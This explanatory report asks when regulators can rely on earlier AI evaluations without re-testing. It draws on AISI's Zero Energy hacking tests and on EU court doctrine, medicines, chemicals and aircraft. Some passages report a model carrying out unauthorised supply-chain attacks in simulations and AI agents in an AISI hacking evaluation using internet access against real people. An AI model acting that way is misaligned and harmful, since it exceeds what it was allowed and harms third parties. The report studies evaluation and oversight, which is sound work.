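# When regulators can rely on earlier evaluations of AI models without re-testing

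## What does it mean to rely on an earlier evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, with a recorded result. It measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The companies that build the most capable models run evaluations before release, as do government institutes and private testing firms. An auditor reads the results when examining the developer, and a regulator may receive them months later as evidence that a model is safe enough to stay on the market. Both must decide whether the earlier result is still good enough or whether someone should run the test again.

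### What evaluations measure

A capability is what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested hacking capability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The models started with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The testers had not planted a route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

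A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of whether models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts) in simulations. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model could be skilled at hacking without being inclined to hack unasked, or the reverse.

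A safeguard is a measure that prevents or detects harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse some requests or filtering its output. The company Scale AI, working with the US government's testing centre CAISSI, wrote 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends and put them to about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The same questions also measure capability, and the best models were about 67% accurate, so a reader who hears that a model "did well" on this test needs to know whether that refers to its refusals or its accuracy.

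### The five parts of a result

Every evaluation result is a claim with five parts: the configuration tested, the question asked, the method and elicitation, the tester, and the date. A problem with any one of them can make it wrong for a regulator to rely on the result.

The configuration tested consists of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), instructions, tools, computing budget and safeguards. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on. A regulator who missed that detail would overestimate what the public could do with the product. Results for one version are also a poor guide to another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges in one hacking test rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6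 Astra. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the software that feeds a model its tasks and tools can alter performance considerably, even when the weights are unchanged. They add that a developer may change a model during the weeks before release, so the released version differs from the one evaluated.

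An evaluation can be sound and still not test the risk a regulator is concerned about. The only goal in Zero Energy was to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and none of the cloud services that most companies now use. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned against taking the test as proof that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so a regulator worried about criminals with AI assistants would need a different test.

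Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full capability, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI presented its Zero Energy results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside scrutiny of AI companies, applies the same reasoning to harmful behaviour generally, describing the worst that an evaluation finds as only a lower bound on the worst possible. This makes failures harder to rely on than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, so it can certainly break into this network, but GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better than its failures suggest if it had been given better tools or a larger budget.

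Faulty methods can also make a model look more capable than it is. A router error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, an advantage AISI had not intended. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs, cites a program that did nothing yet passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of a test built on airline customer service. It also cites a related measure on which performance fell from 60% to 25% when testers required consistent success over eight runs instead of one.

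Who ran the earlier evaluation matters because testers differ in skill, access and interest in the result. A developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring result. Outside testers have less to gain, but they often share a single connection with usage caps, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Companies also grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said of them, "You have to stay on their good side."

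*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The paper also found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These figures cover public scores of every sort, and a regulator with power to demand the underlying files should fare better. But a regulator who has only the published score usually cannot tell whether repeating the test would give the same result.

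An evaluation's date also affects whether a regulator can rely on it. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It spent five months building Zero Energy as a harder successor, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, and had announced two solutions by 1 December. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, though those analyses may have been correct when written. Tests also become outdated. Scale AI's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score on an old public benchmark may partly reflect familiarity with its questions.

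### Accepting, checking and re-testing

Someone who has an earlier result has three choices. They can accept it as it is. They can check part of it, for instance by reading the logs or repeating a few runs, and rely on the earlier work for the rest. Or they can re-test, which means running the evaluation again, in full or in part, instead of accepting the earlier result.

A developer faces this choice whenever it changes a model and wants to reuse its own results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, allows some reuse. Developers of the most capable models need not duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate", according to the part of the code reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The developer has every record and can run any test, but it also has a launch date to meet.

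Auditors have less information to work with. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the EU code calls for external evaluators in many cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early visits by outsiders to developers' offices. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that act over many steps, using tools). METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but could not query the model involved. An auditor in that position has to rely heavily on the developer's own records.

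A regulator usually has even less access to the model. It may have only a report, and it is publicly accountable for its decisions.

Reliance differs from recognition, especially for a regulator. Reliance means giving an earlier evaluation weight in one's own decision while remaining responsible for that decision. Recognition means accepting another body's result or decision as one's own under a standing rule or agreement. The AI Office, the EU body that receives developers' risk reports, would be relying on AISI's findings on Zero Energy if it consulted them while examining one of those reports. It could decide for itself whether to discount them because of the router error. If an agreement bound the Office to adopt AISI's findings, that would be recognition, and the Office would have had to satisfy itself that AISI was competent before signing.

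Accepting a test result also differs from agreeing that the risk is acceptable. Under the EU code, developers first analyse a risk, then separately determine whether it is acceptable. A regulator could accept the result of every Zero Energy run and still let the model stay on sale because it considers the public version's safeguards strong. It could also accept a developer's low danger score but object to the release because it tolerates less risk than the developer.

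### What an evaluation costs

Re-testing everything would remove many of these doubts, but the first obstacle is time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. That includes designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. Outside testers often get less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that external evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses and usually lack time to build new methods or repeat failed tests. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that aviation certification, by contrast, takes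 months.

Financial costs are harder to summarise because prices depend on the model and the length of the tasks. The figures below come from reporting on Zero Energy, the cost survey above, and two technical papers: *EarlyEval* (2026), on cheaper ways of testing agents, and *EarthVerse* (2026), which introduces an earth science benchmark.

| Evaluation | What the figure covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
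| Zero Energy | Median run of GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | $168 | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | Median successful run of GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) | $429 | Help Net Security |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | One pass with a leading model | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| EarthVerse | Claude Fable 5 | $3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| EarthVerse | GPT-5.6 Sol | $2,502 | *EarthVerse* |
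| EarthVerse | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $44 | *EarthVerse* |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | One agent using OpenAI's older o1 model | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The same with eight runs each | About $320,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

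These are mostly prices for running an existing test, and building a new one can cost more. AISI can repeat Zero Energy for a few hundred dollars a run, but a regulator without access to that network would face something like AISI's five months of work. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments also bid for them. Estimates for a whole audit are older and rougher. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, records a business group's figure of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and another commenter's view that audits are cheap relative to the cost of developing a model.

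Some of this spending buys the same information more than once. A developer may pay for a set of tests, a university group for a partial repeat, an audit organisation for tests of the versions it cares about, and a journalist for a spot check. According to the cost survey, this happens because testers publish a single accuracy figure without the detailed outputs that the next team could build on.

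Public testers have limited staff and budgets to spread over many models. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Even with its larger budget, AISI had studied just over 30 systems in two years when it wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers release models quickly and in families. Of the ten models in EarthVerse's cost figures, five are OpenAI's, and three of those are variants of GPT-5.6.

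Testing can cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). During the pause, a regulator who wanted AISI's view of a model's most dangerous hacking skills would have had to use an earlier result or wait.

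A reader of an earlier evaluation can therefore make the mistake of relying on a result that no longer holds, for example by treating GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as evidence about GPT-6 Astra. They can also repeat a test unnecessarily. A thirteenth run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network, with the same settings, would cost about $168 and leave the finding unchanged.

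## When do courts treat a question as already settled?

Judges in the EU have long had to choose between relying on an earlier answer and asking again. National courts apply EU law, but the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court pause a case and ask the Court how to interpret a rule, which lawyers call making a reference. A court of last instance, whose decisions nobody can appeal, must make a reference. This duty is meant to stop any member state from building up case law that conflicts with EU law.

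References to the Court of Justice are slow. In *Remling* (2026), a Dutch court asked its question in December 2023 and got an answer in March 2026. The Court also has limited capacity, and over six decades it has worked out when a court of last instance may decide a question itself instead of referring it. No AI regulator appears to have adopted this test, but it is a useful analogy because a regulator with an earlier evaluation must similarly choose whether to rely on it or re-test.

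### The three exceptions

The oldest exception comes from the Court of Justice's *Da Costa en Schaake NV and Others/Nederlandse Belastingadministratie* (1963). Three companies were contesting Dutch customs duties on goods from West Germany, and a Dutch tax court asked whether the companies could rely directly on the treaty's ban on raising such duties. While the request was pending, the Court answered the same question in another case. It then ruled that an existing interpretation can remove the duty to refer, especially when the new question is "materially identical". But it refused to dismiss the Dutch request, because a national court is always free to ask again. Lawyers call a question the Court has already answered *acte éclairé*.

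The full list of exceptions dates from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), usually written CILFIT. Italian textile firms had paid an inspection levy of 700 lire per quintal (100 kg) of imported wool and believed they owed only 70. They relied on an EU regulation. The health ministry replied that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that there was nothing to ask Luxembourg. Italy's Court of Cassation then asked whether obviousness was a good enough reason not to refer. The Court of Justice accepted that it could be, and held that a court of last instance need not refer a question in three situations:

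- The question is irrelevant, because no possible answer could affect the outcome of the case.
- The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision (*acte éclairé*).
- The right answer is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt" (*acte clair*).

CILFIT also widened *acte éclairé*. An earlier decision can now count even if it came from a different kind of proceeding and the questions are not strictly identical, as long as it dealt with the same point of law.

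### What counts as obvious

Under CILFIT, a judge can treat a question as *acte clair* only if convinced that the Court of Justice, and courts elsewhere in the EU, would find the answer just as obvious. An answer that seems obvious to a lawyer trained in one national system can easily look doubtful to one trained in another.

The judge must also allow for several features that make EU law hard to interpret. All its language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. The EU had seven official languages in 1982 and now has 24. EU law also has its own vocabulary, and a term may mean something different there than in national law. "Working time", for example, can include the hours a firefighter spends on standby at home, if the employer requires them to be able to reach work within eight minutes.

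The judge must also read each provision in the light of EU law as a whole, its objectives, and how far it has developed by the date when the provision applies. An answer that was obvious ten years ago may therefore no longer be obvious. The judge must consider the risk that courts in different countries will reach different answers.

### Bobek's case against the test

Almost no question could meet these conditions if courts took them literally. The most thorough criticism is in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* (Bobek, 2021). An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges before they decide a case. Several of Bobek's predecessors had made similar complaints. One noted that the Court rarely compared all the language versions, and another thought a true *acte clair* about as likely as a unicorn. Bobek argued that the system worked only because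 national courts did not follow CILFIT strictly, and that if they did, the Court's caseload would multiply and the system would soon collapse.

Bobek also showed that courts applied the test unevenly. In September 2015 the Court of Justice decided two cases in which national courts disagreed about EU law. In *X and van Dijk*, it held that the Dutch Supreme Court could treat an answer as obvious even though a lower Dutch court had referred the same question to the Court of Justice. In *Ferreira da Silva e Brito*, it held that Portugal's Supreme Court had to refer the question, because lower courts had reached conflicting decisions and courts across the EU often had trouble with the concept involved. Bobek found the two rulings hard to reconcile. Some national courts had also adopted their own standards. The French supreme courts, for example, often refer a question only when it raises a "serious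 difficulty".

A court that declines to refer a question also risks being proved wrong later. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice found France in breach of the treaty because its highest administrative court had not referred one. The Court inferred that there had been reasonable doubt because its own interpretation of the law differed from that of the French judges, who could not have known the Court's interpretation when they ruled. Millet (2022) calls this assessment perplexing in *Cilfit Still Fits*.

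Bobek traced these problems to a mismatch between the duty and its exceptions. The duty is there to keep the interpretation of EU law uniform, but *acte clair* depends largely on whether one judge has doubts about one case. He proposed that a court of last instance should have to refer only if three conditions all hold:

- The case raises a general issue about what EU law means, as opposed to how it applies to particular facts.
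- There is objectively more than one reasonably possible interpretation.
- Existing case law does not supply the answer, or the national court wants to depart from that case law.

A court that did not refer a question to the Court of Justice would have to say which condition was missing and why. Bobek illustrated the distinction between meaning and application with EU rules on air passengers' rights, which treat "extraordinary circumstances" differently from ordinary disruption. The Court of Justice defined that phrase early on. National courts then asked it whether the definition covered a collision with a bird, a volcanic eruption, an unruly passenger and debris on a runway. Bobek would leave such cases to the national courts, which already have the definition. For his second condition, conflicting final judgments would be enough to show that more than one interpretation was possible. Judges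 would not have to search for such conflicts, but they could not ignore one that a party pointed out.

The governments in the case disagreed about whether change was needed. Germany and the European Commission saw no reason to revisit CILFIT, and Germany said the criteria had withstood the test of time. France, like Bobek, wanted the duty to cover general questions of interpretation and not the application of EU law to particular facts. Italy thought a court should be in breach only if it ignored a party's question or dismissed it without giving reasons. Bobek anticipated the objection that his test would neglect individual litigants, whose cases a court might still decide wrongly. He replied that CILFIT had never given them a way to enforce the duty, and that no court system as decentralised as the EU's could ensure the right outcome in every case.

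### What the Court changed

The Court of Justice did not adopt Bobek's proposal. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (October 2021), it kept all three exceptions, along with the condition that the answer must seem equally obvious to other courts. But *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort* (Koutrakos, 2021) explains that the judgment made *acte clair* easier to apply. Judges need not examine every language version, though they must bear in mind any differences they know about. A rival interpretation creates doubt only if it is sufficiently plausible. When judges learn of conflicting decisions, within one country or between countries, they must be "particularly vigilant".

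The biggest change was a duty to give reasons. A court of last instance that does not refer a question must show which of the three exceptions applies, according to the text reproduced by the EU's fundamental rights agency in *CJEU Case C-561/19 / Judgment* (2021). Scholars disagree about how far the judgment relaxed the rest of the test. Millet, who had worked on Bobek's draft opinion, thinks CILFIT largely survived, while Morten Broberg and Niels Fenger think the Court loosened it significantly.

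The Court of Justice has since extended the duty to give reasons in *KUBERA v Republika Slovenija* (2024), which arose after Slovenian customs officers detained Red Bull imported from Türkiye. The importer wanted to appeal to the Slovenian Supreme Court, which chooses its cases by their legal importance and could reject the rest with a general statement. The Court of Justice ruled that a supreme court may not turn away an appeal that raises a question of EU law without checking whether it must refer the question to the Court of Justice. If it relies on an exception, it must say which one. EU Law Live's *Consorzio Italian Management Reloaded* noted that the Court of Justice again declined to revise the exceptions.

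In *Remling*, the Dutch authorities had refused a residence permit to a Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch. The country's highest administrative court wanted to dismiss his appeal with a few stock sentences, as Dutch law allowed. Its immigration chamber had given only summary reasons in 85% of the 11,047 cases it decided between 2020 and 2023. The Court of Justice held that a court may keep its reasons short but must explain "specifically and concretely" why an exception applies. It must do so whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody asks for a reference. Isak Nilsson argues for a similar rule in the Nordic Journal of European Law (2026), because the European Court of Human Rights requires such reasons only when a party has asked for a reference, which leaves gaps.

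How much a court must write depends on the exception. A brief explanation is usually enough for an irrelevant question, and citing the earlier ruling may be enough for a question materially identical to one already decided. If the earlier ruling dealt with a related but different question, the court may have to say more. It will generally have to say the most when it claims that an answer is obvious, because it must explain why it is convinced that other courts would agree, though it need not prove this in detail. A court may also adopt the lower court's reasons if it says so and the lower court addressed the exception.

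*Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral*, a commentary on KUBERA, warns that applying this duty rigorously threatens effective decision-making in the highest national courts. *The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* notes that *acte clair* cannot become a purely objective test, because the importance of a case and the practical value of an answer also influence judges. Written reasons let other people examine this judgement, though they do not remove it.

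### Translating the test to AI evaluations

In the analogy, the regulator is the national court, the earlier evaluation is the earlier ruling, and a re-test is a reference. Each condition then becomes a question about the evaluation.

| Condition in EU law | Question for the AI regulator |
|---|---|
| The answer could affect the outcome | Could any result of a new test change the decision? |
| The question is materially identical | Did the earlier test cover the same configuration and the same risk? |
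| The Court has already answered | Did an evaluator with enough standing produce the result? |
| Other courts would find the answer equally obvious | Would other competent evaluators draw the same conclusion from the evidence? |
| The language versions agree | Do different tests of the same ability point the same way? |
| EU law has its own vocabulary | Do the evaluator and the regulator mean the same thing by terms such as "success"? |
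| The law may have evolved | Does the result still describe the model now in use? |
| No rival interpretation is sufficiently plausible | Could weak elicitation or a faulty test explain the result? |
| The court gives written reasons | Can the regulator state which result it relies on, and why? |
| The court may ask again | Can the regulator still order a new test later? |

Whether a re-test could change the regulator's decision is often the easiest question to answer. Suppose a regulator requires strong safeguards for any model that can break into Zero Energy, the simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken in, so the regulator would still require the safeguards even if the model failed to do it again in a re-test.

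If the regulator instead wants to know whether members of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack such a network, the question is no longer materially identical, because the earlier evaluation tested the model with its safeguards switched off. The regulator could still rely on that result for the model's underlying capability, much as a court draws on a related ruling, and test only the safeguards.

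GPT-5.6 Sol's developer might think the model's failures on the same network make it obvious that it cannot break in, but another evaluator could reasonably blame weak elicitation. That explanation is plausible enough that a regulator would have to address it before calling the answer obvious.

The duty to give reasons is the easiest of the conditions to transfer to AI regulation. A regulator relying on a test of an identical configuration could simply cite the report. If the configuration had changed, the regulator would explain why the change did not matter to the question being decided. If it thought a risk so obviously low that no test was necessary, it would have to explain why other competent evaluators would agree. A stock statement that someone had already assessed the model would not be enough, just as the Dutch court's stock sentences were not. The regulator could adopt an auditor's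 reasons, but only if the auditor had addressed the same point.

Just as courts remain free to ask again, a regulator that relies on a result in one decision should remain free to re-test before the next. Bobek's opinion suggests that a national court may follow an existing ruling without making a reference, but must make one if it wants to depart from that ruling. By analogy, a regulator that wants to reject a sound evaluation should commission a new test or identify a fault in the old one, rather than simply substitute its own view.

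### Where the analogy breaks

A legal text stays the same until a legislature amends it, and amendments are public, so two courts that disagree about a regulation at least know they are reading the same one. A developer, by contrast, can change a model's weights, instructions or safeguards while keeping the product's name, and users can connect an unchanged model to new tools. A regulator must therefore first find out whether the model on the market is the one the evaluator tested. CILFIT does require judges to consider how the law has evolved, but they can look that up, whereas a regulator may depend on the developer to disclose what has changed.

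A ruling also settles what a rule means. Once the Court of Justice has interpreted a provision, national courts must use that interpretation unless the Court revises it. An evaluation only estimates how dangerous a model is, and its conclusion does not change the danger. Even a flawless test leaves statistical uncertainty. For example, a model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would still fail twelve independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

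Bobek distinguishes between the meaning of a rule and its application. In his air travel example, the Court defines "extraordinary circumstances" once, and national courts decide whether each new event fits the definition. In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to that definition is a method or a threshold, such as what counts as breaking into Zero Energy. Whether a particular model can do it is a question of application that must be answered again for each model. The court doctrine therefore supports reusing an accepted method more strongly than it supports applying one model's result to another.

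AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the Court of Justice. *Acte éclairé* works because that court's interpretation of EU law binds all the others, and a reference to it can end a dispute between national courts. The UK institute, its US counterpart and a private testing firm can each evaluate the same model, but none can settle the matter for the others. If they disagree, they can only compare their methods and test again. A regulator therefore has to decide for itself whose result deserves weight, and must rely more on agreement among evaluators. That agreement is often impossible to check, since nearly every public benchmark result comes from a single party.

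## What do other regulators require before accepting earlier tests?

Regulators of medicines, chemicals, aircraft and medical devices routinely accept earlier tests, as do auditors of company accounts. Their rules suit AI evaluation better than court doctrine does, because they cover products and businesses that can change after someone has examined them.

| Field | What the later body accepts | Main conditions | What reopens the question |
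|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Another regulator's assessment | Same product, trusted regulator, full report | A changed product or new safety information |
| Chemicals | Laboratory data | Agreed test method, inspected laboratory | Signs of false or badly run studies |
| Aircraft | Another authority's approval of a design | Agreement between the authorities, review of selected topics | Design changes, accidents |
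| Medical devices (US) | Similarity to an earlier device | Same intended use, no new safety questions | Significant changes, safety problems |
| Company accounts | Another auditor's or expert's work | Competence, independence, review of the work | New facts, changed controls, the passing of time |

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a medicine worldwide must apply to dozens of national regulators, many of which lack the staff to review the whole application. The World Health Organization, or WHO, encourages them to rely on the work of a regulator they trust. Its guidance from 2021 describes four levels of reliance, each involving more work than the last:

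- Check that the product is the same one the other regulator assessed.
- Confirm that the assessment also applies locally, for example that the medicine stays stable in a hotter climate.
- Carry out a shortened review of the data, using the other regulator's report.
- Assess the product jointly with other regulators.

Regulators should check that a product is the same as the one evaluated earlier. Its essential characteristics must be identical, including its ingredients, strength, intended use, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient. The results of the supporting studies should match too. The manufacturer should confirm all this and report anything it has learned about the product since the first application. If the products differ, the regulator may still be able to rely on the earlier evaluation, but the manufacturer has to justify the difference and the regulator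 has to consider its effects.

The regulator also needs to know how the earlier decision was made. WHO describes lack of access to complete assessments as a major barrier. It recommends relying on the original assessment, but accepts that regulators sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on someone else's work.

WHO also runs a process called prequalification, in which it evaluates some products, inspects their factories and shares its unredacted reports with national regulators. According to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*, regulators who use this procedure commit to deciding within 90 days and need not repeat the full assessment or the factory inspection. The applicant must submit the same dossier that WHO approved, apart from minor administrative differences. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro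 diagnostics* lists criteria for diagnostic tests that also require the same regulatory version, manufacturing site, quality system, component suppliers and labelling. A manufacturer that moves production to another factory could therefore lose access to the faster route.

Some evidence suggests that WHO's checks identify good products. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. The two groups probably came from different kinds of manufacturer, so the gap does not measure the effect of the checks alone.

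Reliance can also save months. In *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, Litsiou, Snow and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot run by their employer, AstraZeneca, for a new use of one of its lung cancer drugs. The company gave national regulators the European Medicines Agency's full assessment, along with the agency's questions and the company's answers. Nine regulators that formally joined the pilot and approved the new use before the pilot ended took 4.8 months on average, compared with the standard 7.8. However, the pilot had no control group, and some regulators that received the documents without joining were also fast, including Oman's, which approved the new use in a week.

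The regulators in the pilot still made their own decisions. Seven approved the drug's new use without asking questions, while Colombia's regulator asked for more data on how long patients survived.

Companies like reliance but disagree with some regulators about sameness, meaning whether a product is the same as the one already assessed. *Reliance into Action* (Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 42 companies in which 95% saw shorter approval times as a benefit and 44% named strict interpretations of sameness as an obstacle. The physical product may be the same even when the paperwork differs. For example, if an application includes a factory that the EMA never assessed, the relying regulator can review the evidence about that factory and rely on the EMA's assessment for the rest.

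*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* reports that a UK route for recognising other regulators' approvals excludes medicines with a first-in-class active substance and those with only conditional approval elsewhere. New Zealand has proposed requiring approvals from two major regulators instead of one. The paper describes both restrictions as obstacles to faster access. But they keep a full local review for the cases where a single regulator is most likely to have missed something.

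After a medicine changes, it may no longer be the same product that another agency assessed, but regulators can rely on another agency's assessment of the change too. Singapore has a faster route for a change if one of its five reference agencies has approved an identical one. WHO advises regulators that rely on other agencies to keep their own experts for work such as monitoring side effects locally.

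### Chemicals

The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), obliges members and other countries that have joined the system to accept each other's chemical safety studies. To qualify, a study must follow an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The receiving country still decides which tests it requires and what the results mean, so two countries could accept the same toxicity study and set different limits for the chemical.

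More than 160 test guidelines specify how to measure properties such as toxicity, while Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory organises and records its work. It requires each study to have a written plan, a director with overall responsibility, original records, and quality checks by people independent of the study. A study can meet these requirements and still be the wrong test for a particular risk. The OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* therefore covers only whether a study complied with Good Laboratory Practice, and leaves the study's scientific interpretation to the regulator.

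These rules followed a major fraud, which showed that one dishonest tester can undermine every decision that relies on its data. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories was the largest private laboratory in the US. *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023) reports that the laboratory conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of the tests done by private US laboratories. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on the laboratory's data. An EPA notice on laboratory standards records that many of those products later needed lengthy retesting, and that a court found three former officials of the laboratory guilty of mail fraud.

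According to a Government of Canada document, the OECD added inspections in 1989, when it limited mutual acceptance to countries with an authority that inspects laboratories and audits individual studies. A regulator in one country can therefore rely on inspectors in another, as well as on the laboratory itself.

The savings are large, though the exact figure rests on an assumption. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net benefit of its chemical safety programme at €309.5 million a year, after costs of €8.4 million. Almost all of this comes from avoiding repeat tests. For pesticides, the OECD calculated the saving as follows:

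1. Companies introduced 11 new pesticides in a year, and each needed about €21.5 million of testing. Testing all of them once cost €236.5 million.
2. They sold these products in an average of 3.5 world regions, so regulators in another 2.5 regions had to decide whether to accept the data.
3. Without the agreement, those regulators would have refused an estimated 35% of the data. Repeating the tests would have cost €236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €206.9 million.

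The 35% refusal rate comes from a survey of industry, which benefits from the system. If the true rate were half as high, the saving on pesticides would be half as large. The OECD considers its estimate conservative because regulators would be unlikely to accept so much data if it were produced by different methods. It also estimates that mutual acceptance spares about 22,800 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

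Inspection is the weaker part of the system. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories each year from 2009 to 2013. At that rate, the EPA would inspect an average laboratory once every 17 to 27 years.

Inspections can still lead a regulator to stop accepting data. In May 2024, the EPA stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India, after an inspection by India's monitoring authority raised the possibility of falsified data (EPA, 2024). The EPA did not wait for proof that each study was false.

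### Aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the aviation authority in the manufacturer's country must certify the design. Other authorities then validate that certificate by issuing their own approval, based largely on the first authority's findings. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the US and EU authorities accept some of each other's approvals outright. For major new designs, the validating authority reviews selected topics, such as new technology or differences between US and EU rules.

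The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

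EASA was relying on the FAA, which was in turn relying on Boeing. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. This is practical because the employees know the design well and the FAA could not check every part itself. But the FAA has to know enough about a design to decide which findings to delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

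Boeing had also changed the MCAS software during development, extending it from unusual high-speed manoeuvres to lower speeds and letting it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the wider role. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. An assessment of the earlier version could not show whether the final one was safe, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it that the software had changed.

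Boeing also did not give the FAA a test result on pilot reaction time. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and that the pilot judged the outcome catastrophic.

Boeing certified the MAX as a change to a design the FAA first approved in 1967. The rules for changed aircraft let unaffected parts meet older requirements, which avoids re-testing systems with a long safety record. They also allow exceptions where a newer requirement would be impractical, and the MAX did not have to meet some modern standards for cockpit alerts. But this approach can miss cases where a new part makes an old one inadequate. When MCAS malfunctioned, pilots had to work out what was wrong while several older warnings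 went off at once. The review panel recommended that authorities assess every change for its effects on the whole aircraft.

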